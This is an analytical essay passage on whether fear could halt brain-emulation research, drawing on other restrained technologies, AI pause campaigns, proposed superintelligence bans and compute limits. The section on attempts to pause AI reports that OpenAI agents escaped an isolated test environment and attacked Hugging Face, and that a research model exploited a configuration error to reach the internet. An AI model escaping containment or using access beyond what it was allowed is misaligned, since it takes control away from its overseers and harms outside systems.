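Only human cloning seems to have stopped everywhere. Unlike in the other cases, nearly every government opposed it, few people wanted it, and failed attempts would have harmed children. None of the other restrictions had comparable international support, so people who wanted the technology could usually find a country or funder willing to provide it.

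Work that moves to other countries may be worse or slower than the original. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* observes that Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research remained in the West. A restriction in the leading country can therefore delay a technology even when other countries are free to continue, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind they are.

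American regulators relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA research within a few years, as experiments continued without an accident. Evidence of safety had less influence on restrictions on GM crops, which many European countries still banned after people elsewhere had eaten them for two decades. Scientists decide what counts as reassuring evidence in a laboratory, but shoppers can reject a product for any reason, including concerns that no experiment could resolve.

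### Forgotten cases and selection bias

These five cases are well known because people argued about them in public. A technology that its inventors abandoned early may leave only an old proposal in an archive, so a list of famous controversies can miss the cases where restraint succeeded most completely.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget weapons that nobody built. He mentions a bomb that Edward Teller planned but never built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. In an online comment, Maas says his full list has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still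 need proper investigation.

Fear explains only some of Maas's examples. Investors wrongly thought Parliament had banned mechanised sawmills, so England went without them for centuries. Officials cancelled an early Soviet computer network after political infighting. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. He also includes Project West Ford, an American scheme to put millions of copper needles into orbit for radio communication. The United States launched the needles in 1963, and communications satellites then made the scheme unnecessary.

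Maas recognises that motives are hard to establish, and says that in a few cases restraint reflected genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. He also warns that when a government drops a project because it is dangerous, later historians may wrongly assume that it could never have worked.

AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This excludes projects that were merely unprofitable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials) and others it has not yet studied, such as airships and recreational drugs.

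In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This can show within weeks whether the vaccine works, because researchers don't have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran a challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until several vaccines had been approved. The group blames the incentives of ethics boards, which are criticized if a volunteer dies but get little credit for lives saved by an earlier vaccine.

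AI Impacts' estimate of the deaths caused by the vaccine delay is shaky. Its case list gives 100,000 to a million, while its essay on lessons from the project gives only "many thousands". It is also unclear whether any drug company was ever tempted, since selling a vaccine a month earlier might have earned it little extra. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would have profited the best reason to doubt its cases.

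Its method also creates a bias, because the researchers look for technologies that people resisted but never count the ones that went ahead anyway. Suppose public opposition stops 10 technologies and fails to stop 90, so the true success rate is 10 percent. A researcher who overlooks half of the successes and nine tenths of the failures will find 5 successes and 9 failures, and calculate a rate of 36 percent. A collection can therefore miss many forgotten successes, as Maas fears, and still make restraint look more common than it is.

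Both collections are good evidence that people can resist a profitable technology, but they cannot show how often this happens, because neither was designed as a representative sample. A fairer sample would start with every technology that frightened the public in, say, 1970, and follow them all, whatever the outcome.

Cases of restraint can suggest what makes it easier. Maas lists a long development path with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He drew these features from such cases, so they need testing against technologies that went ahead. Public aversion was not enough to stop GM crops, because farmers in countries where aversion was weaker could plant them and sell the harvest to Europe as animal feed.

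## Whether fear would stop brain emulation research

No government has tried to halt brain emulation, so anyone judging premises 5 and 6 has to reason from other technologies. The closest current case is AI, whose opponents also fear superintelligence and have been calling for a pause since 2023. In the second half of 2026, two leading AI companies stopped part of their work.

### Attempts to pause AI

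In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No major laboratory stopped, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Rep. Sherman's office wrote in *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page promoting a bill on AI threats, that "The pause didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely." The nearest thing to a halt that spring was in Italy, where the data-protection authority's privacy objections led OpenAI to withdraw its chatbot, ChatGPT, for about four weeks.

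The institute went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No company stopped work in response. Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. The first large pause came a few weeks later, but it had a more immediate cause.

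That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that one kind of training stopped for two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models, repaired its defences, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed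 Government Sites* links the pause to different incidents, but in both accounts OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would start training its next large model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the company may extend the delay if security is still inadequate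 in January.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day the training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it still released new models in November. The blog's author accepts that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

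| Attempt | What stopped | For how long | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No known training | None | None |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | No known training | None | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some frontier training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Escape and attack in July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Unauthorised internet access |
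| Anthropic, November 2026 | Initial training of its next large model | At least six weeks planned | Company policy |

Public fear may have made the company pauses more likely, since a firm that expects regulation has reason to look careful. But the two pauses that have ended lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end each one. Neither company wants a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

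Fear has had a clearer effect on the laws that American politicians propose. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress protects the public from AI. The bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to a committee. Its list of reasons quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, so those campaigns gave a legislator arguments even though they stopped no training.

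In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The day before they announced it, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His administration has preferred voluntary measures, such as a process for developers to share models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* dates to June.

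Large Democratic gains in the November elections and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But any bill the old Congress has not passed lapses in early January 2027, so supporters of a ban would have to start again with a new bill, which Trump could veto.

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". So far, such incidents have stopped more AI training than the campaigns have. This matters for premise 5 because brain emulation may not produce one before it succeeds.

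### Why emulation would be easier to stop than AI

AI companies earn billions of dollars from their products and can spend some of it resisting a ban, but brain emulation has almost no customers to provide that money. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably below 5,000 even including people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They write that in so small a community, one person's presence or absence can profoundly affect progress. A scandal that persuaded 100 of the 500 to choose safer careers would therefore set back brain emulation far more than losing 100 people would set back the AI industry.

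The field also depends on few sources of money. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend specialised startups and focused research organisations, which are temporary institutes built around one engineering goal, and say that these need reliable long-term funding. A university laboratory that loses one grant can often continue on another, but an institute with a single donor may close if that donor becomes nervous, even if no legislature bans the research.

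A project to scan a whole human brain would be hard to hide. It would have to order more microscopes than the industry makes in decades at its current rate. Processing the tissue for a one-year scan would take 1,000 to 2,000 people, and the raw images would fill roughly a billion terabytes, or 10 million after hundredfold compression. A secret AI project would be easier to hide because it can rent chips in a data centre that looks like any other.

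Mapping a brain destroys it, so every human connectome also requires the brain of someone who has died, and many countries regulate who may use human remains and for what purpose. Hospitals and brain banks, which store donated tissue for research, care a great deal about public trust. In the 1990s, pathologists at Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool kept children's organs without their parents' consent, and the outrage helped produce a stricter national law. Brain banks could refuse to supply emulation projects long before a government required it.

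Past research halts that scientists followed worked best in small fields with plenty of other work to do. Emulation researchers who give up on emulating a human brain would also have other work, since they can continue mapping fly brains.

### Why it would be harder to stop

That last point also weakens the case for a halt, because most of the work continues. Zanichelli and colleagues report that many scientists want emulations to understand perception, memory and decisions, while clinicians hope to use them to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. The Carboncopies Foundation expects emulation to "inevitably intersect with medicine and patient care".

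A laboratory could evade a law against scanning human brain tissue for emulation by claiming a different purpose. Mapping a piece of cortex from an epilepsy patient takes the same microscopes, chemicals and tracing software as an emulation project, and produces the same kind of file. If legislators banned the scan itself, they would take research away from people with epilepsy and risk losing their families' votes. They could instead ban only the final step of assembling and running a whole human brain, but nearly everything before it could then go ahead. Legislators faced the same kind of choice over therapeutic cloning, and in the United States it prevented any federal law.

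The final step may also arrive with little warning. An AI company can discover that its system has broken into another company's computers, then stop and repair its defences, but an emulated mouse would give no such warning. An early human emulation might babble, or behave normally for a minute and then stop working properly. It would cost about 40,000 dollars an hour to run, so it would be unlikely to be running uncontrolled on the internet. The public could well feel horror or pity at this stage, which might lead to restrictions. But nobody could lose control of a superintelligent emulation until someone had built and improved one, so campaigners would have to rely on argument, as the letters of 2023 and 2025 did.

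If one country stopped the research, others could continue it. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons came from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, and one of the most advanced models of the worm *C. elegans* came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Carboncopies has nearly 100 team members across North America, Europe and elsewhere. Much of the field's data is already public and cannot be recalled, including the results of a project that recorded and then mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

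People who want to slow AI have the same difficulty with other countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause its AI research to show that it is serious, try very hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as competition allowed if China kept racing. A country might give up less by pausing emulation research, since no country now expects emulation to decide a war or an economic contest. But a government that came to believe emulation could produce superintelligence would see its rivals' research the way Lifland sees China's AI.

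Some of the obstacles that make a halt easy today will also shrink. Buying the 20,000 chips that one emulation needs would be conspicuous in 2026. If memory prices fell as fast as they did before 2008, the same capacity would cost as much as two of today's chips by about 2045. Even if prices fall more slowly, the computer may be the easiest part to obtain by the time most forecasters expect a human emulation.

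Regulators could intervene more effectively by restricting microscopes and brain tissue, but only until someone completes the first scan of a human brain. The scan's three to five petabytes of data on synapses and connections would fit on about 200 large hard drives, and anyone with a copy could run it without a scanner, brain tissue or neuroscientists. Restrictions on scanning would therefore have to prevent that first scan, or at least keep it secure.

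Whether fear could stop the research depends on the stage. Public fear could plausibly stop an openly declared project to emulate a human brain in a democratic country, perhaps for years, because the project would be large and expensive and have few supporters. Stopping the research that makes such a project possible would mean stopping much of modern neuroscience, and nothing in the AI campaign suggests that fear of a machine that is still far off could do that.

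### Whether existing and proposed laws would cover emulation

Research ethics law mostly protects living people and animals. The main American rule for research on human subjects defines a subject as a living individual, so it usually doesn't cover work on a dead donor's brain, although state laws require consent to the donation. England's Human Tissue Act of 2004 requires consent and a licence to store tissue for research. These laws regulate how a laboratory obtains a brain but place few limits on what it may compute afterwards.

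Cutting up a healthy living person's brain would be homicide almost everywhere, even with written consent. In the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, some patients who choose an assisted death already donate their organs, and a donor could conceivably leave a brain to an emulation project in the same way. So the law largely rules out the frightening scenario in which a company kills volunteers to upload them, but it leaves room for research using the brains of donors who have already died.

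An emulation would have no legal protection of its own. Animal welfare laws apply to living animals, and a model of a mouse is legally a computer program. A court could extend these laws to emulations only by interpreting them far beyond their wording, so a government that wanted to stop digital suffering would need a new law.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. They recommended that governments protect mental privacy and the data that devices collect from people's nervous systems. These protections could affect the recordings from living brains that modellers need. But the recommendation sets conditions on the use of neurotechnology and does not outlaw brain modelling. It is legally binding only in countries that write it into national law.

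Proposed bans on superintelligence come much closer to prohibiting brain emulation. Sanders and Casar's bill, summarized in the one-page *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Under this wording, a faithful, working copy of an ordinary person would be illegal even if it weren't superintelligent, because it would match human performance by definition.

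Common Dreams quotes a narrower version, covering AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". This version would allow an unimproved emulation. But if the owner added chips so that it did five days' thinking in one day, a court might decide that it exceeded human performance and was therefore illegal.

Both definitions refer to artificial intelligence, and the summary does not explain the term, so a company could argue that its emulation is a natural intelligence running on a new machine. A judge who considered the purpose of the law would probably reject that argument, but a company that expected to win might use it to raise money.

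The bill would also allow the earlier stages of the research. A connectome has no abilities, a mouse emulation doesn't match a human, and a frozen human emulation might fail too many tasks to qualify. Researchers could legally finish almost all the preparation and then do the last step abroad. Sanders and Casar partly anticipate this, since they want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

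OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested a limit that would apply at an even later stage. On 30 November 2026 they called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. If a law applied this to every kind of mind in software, the first emulation would be well within the limit, and the law would begin to restrict it only as its owners made it more capable.

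Europe's AI Act exempts AI systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. This exemption could matter more in practice than the Act's definitions. Under it, a university could probably run a human emulation as an experiment, though it could not sell the emulation's services.

Limits on computing power would affect emulation by accident. One bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "covered data center" as a group of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision that AI uses. A single emulation running on 20,000 of these chips would fall outside the definition, because their combined capacity of 2 × 10^19 is a fifth of the threshold, or two fifths if officials count the chip's faster 8-bit operations. A team of five emulations in one building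 would meet the definition.

A limit on theoretical capacity would also be stricter for emulations than for other AI, once it applied. Most of an H100's theoretical speed comes from circuits that multiply large matrices. AI models use these circuits constantly, but brain simulations can hardly use them. An emulation gets about a fifteenth of the chip's advertised 16-bit speed, but all of that speed would count toward the limit.

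Treaty proposals often limit the amount of computing in a training run. Researchers at MIRI, for example, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would restrict the scale of AI training and monitor large groups of chips. Such a limit is hard to apply to brain emulation. Ordinary AI developers train a model first and then mostly use it unchanged, but an emulation that can learn alters its synapses whenever it runs. If inspectors counted all of its running time as training, it would reach a limit of 10^24 operations in 12 to 39 days, assuming an efficient program that performs between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second. If they counted none of it, the emulation could run for centuries without reaching the limit. A treaty's definition of training could therefore ban brain emulation or exempt it, even if the drafters never discussed it.

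A moratorium on building new data centres would have the least effect, because the chips in existing ones could already run hundreds or thousands of brain emulations if anyone had developed one.

### Fear as a source of funding

Fear of AI could also speed up brain emulation. People who expect other AI to be alien or uncontrollable may prefer a superintelligence that began as a person. Zanichelli and colleagues list a similar hope among the motives for the research. The stated mission of Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, also appeals to people who worry about their place in a world with advanced AI.

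Funding the research would not take much money. Direct spending on brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a donor or company put a thousandth of that sum, about 81 million dollars, into emulation each year, it would be spending several times the field's present budget.

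Carboncopies names several new ventures connected with emulation, including ConnectomicAGI and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's company Memazing. These ventures are weak evidence that fear of AI draws money and researchers to emulation, because enthusiasm for AI could explain them just as well. Better evidence would be a large donor citing AI risk as the reason for a gift, or large numbers of AI safety researchers moving into neuroscience.

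A ban on other AI would make the effect stronger. Chips would become cheaper if companies could no longer use them to train larger models, and skilled engineers would be looking for work. Investors who still wanted superhuman intelligence would have one fewer legal way to get it. The same ban might cover emulation, depending on its definitions, but donors act faster than legislatures. Fearful donors could fund ten years of emulation research before fear led to a law against it, and by then the field would have investors and employees to defend it.

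The timing therefore also affects premise 6. Emulation is easy to restrict today partly because so few people would lose anything from a restriction, and each large gift increases that number.

### How much a halt would delay emulation

A restriction rarely covers everyone, and some of the people it covers move their work elsewhere. A simple formula shows how much difference this makes:

lost progress = T × s × (1 − d)

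Here T is the length of the halt in years, s is the share of the worldwide effort it covers, and d is the share of the restricted effort that continues elsewhere. One year of progress means what the whole field would achieve in a year without the halt. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose countries that account for 60 percent of emulation research halt it for ten years. If none of their researchers move elsewhere, the remaining 40 percent of the effort produces four years of progress in that time, so the field loses six years. If half of the restricted researchers find a way to continue, 70 percent of the effort survives and the loss falls to three years.

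Researchers who move usually become less productive. If those who moved were only half as productive, the loss would be 4.5 years. If nobody moved and the restricted laboratories needed two more years after the halt to rehire and retrain, the loss would be 7.2 years. Donations motivated by fear would reduce the loss. If half the restricted effort moved at full productivity, donations that added 30 percent to the original worldwide effort, spent where the research was legal, would cancel the remaining loss.

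The formula's main weakness is that it assumes one researcher's work can replace another's. If the countries that halted research made the only microscopes good enough for a human brain, their halt could delay the first emulation by the full ten years, even if they did only a small share of the work. If instead they halted a part of the work that was ahead of the rest, there might be no delay. For example, suppose scanning would have been ready in 2050 and affordable computers in 2060. If a halt delayed scanning until 2056, the first emulation would still arrive in 2060.

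Based on Sandberg's model, this second possibility seems serious. Computing power was the last obstacle in more than half of his scenarios, and a law against scanning brains would not slow the chip industry. If the newer, lower estimates of the computing required are right, a halt on scanning or neuroscience is more likely to delay emulation.

Even a delay of three to six years is small compared with the spread of forecasts for the first emulation, so historians might have trouble telling whether the halt had postponed it at all. But if emulation and another kind of AI were close to being achieved at about the same time, the delay could still determine which came first.

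### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom offers a general reason to expect any halt to fail eventually. His technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence*, is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, and if emulating and improving a human brain is possible and counts as such a capability, any civilisation that keeps doing research will eventually do it.

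A temporary halt would not be evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, because he gives no date. Suppose emulation requires 25 years of work at full effort, starting in 2026. Without interruption, researchers would finish in 2051. If fear stopped every laboratory in the world for ten years and work then resumed at full strength, they would finish in 2061. The prediction that fear would stop the research would have held for a decade, and the conjecture would still be correct.

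The conjecture is very hard to test because only a permanent halt would refute it, and no one can observe that a halt is permanent. For example, nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the three decades since Dolly the sheep, but the conjecture's defenders can reply that three decades is a short time.

Research could also "effectively cease" while someone is still working on it, if effort falls so quickly that the project never finishes. Suppose effort halves every decade. The first ten years produce ten years' worth of progress, the next ten produce five, the next two and a half, and the total never exceeds 20. A project that needs 25 years' worth will never be complete. Stigma could cause such a decline without any ban, as older researchers retired and few students replaced them. But a later revival would add to the total progress, and knowledge from the rest of neuroscience would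 meanwhile keep reducing the work left to do.

Bostrom's condition is about research in general, so the gradual end of one field doesn't satisfy it. If only emulation research stopped permanently, the conjecture would be false unless people had obtained the same capability by other means. That exception may matter most for brain emulation, because the capability people want could be cheap and very powerful intelligence, which another kind of AI would provide. Brain emulation could then remain unbuilt indefinitely, and fear would have little to do with it.

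Restrictions could still be useful even if the conjecture is true. Bostrom argues that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. By this reasoning, a ten-year halt on brain emulation could be worthwhile if researchers used the time to find out whether an emulation can suffer, or how to control one that has become more intelligent than its makers.
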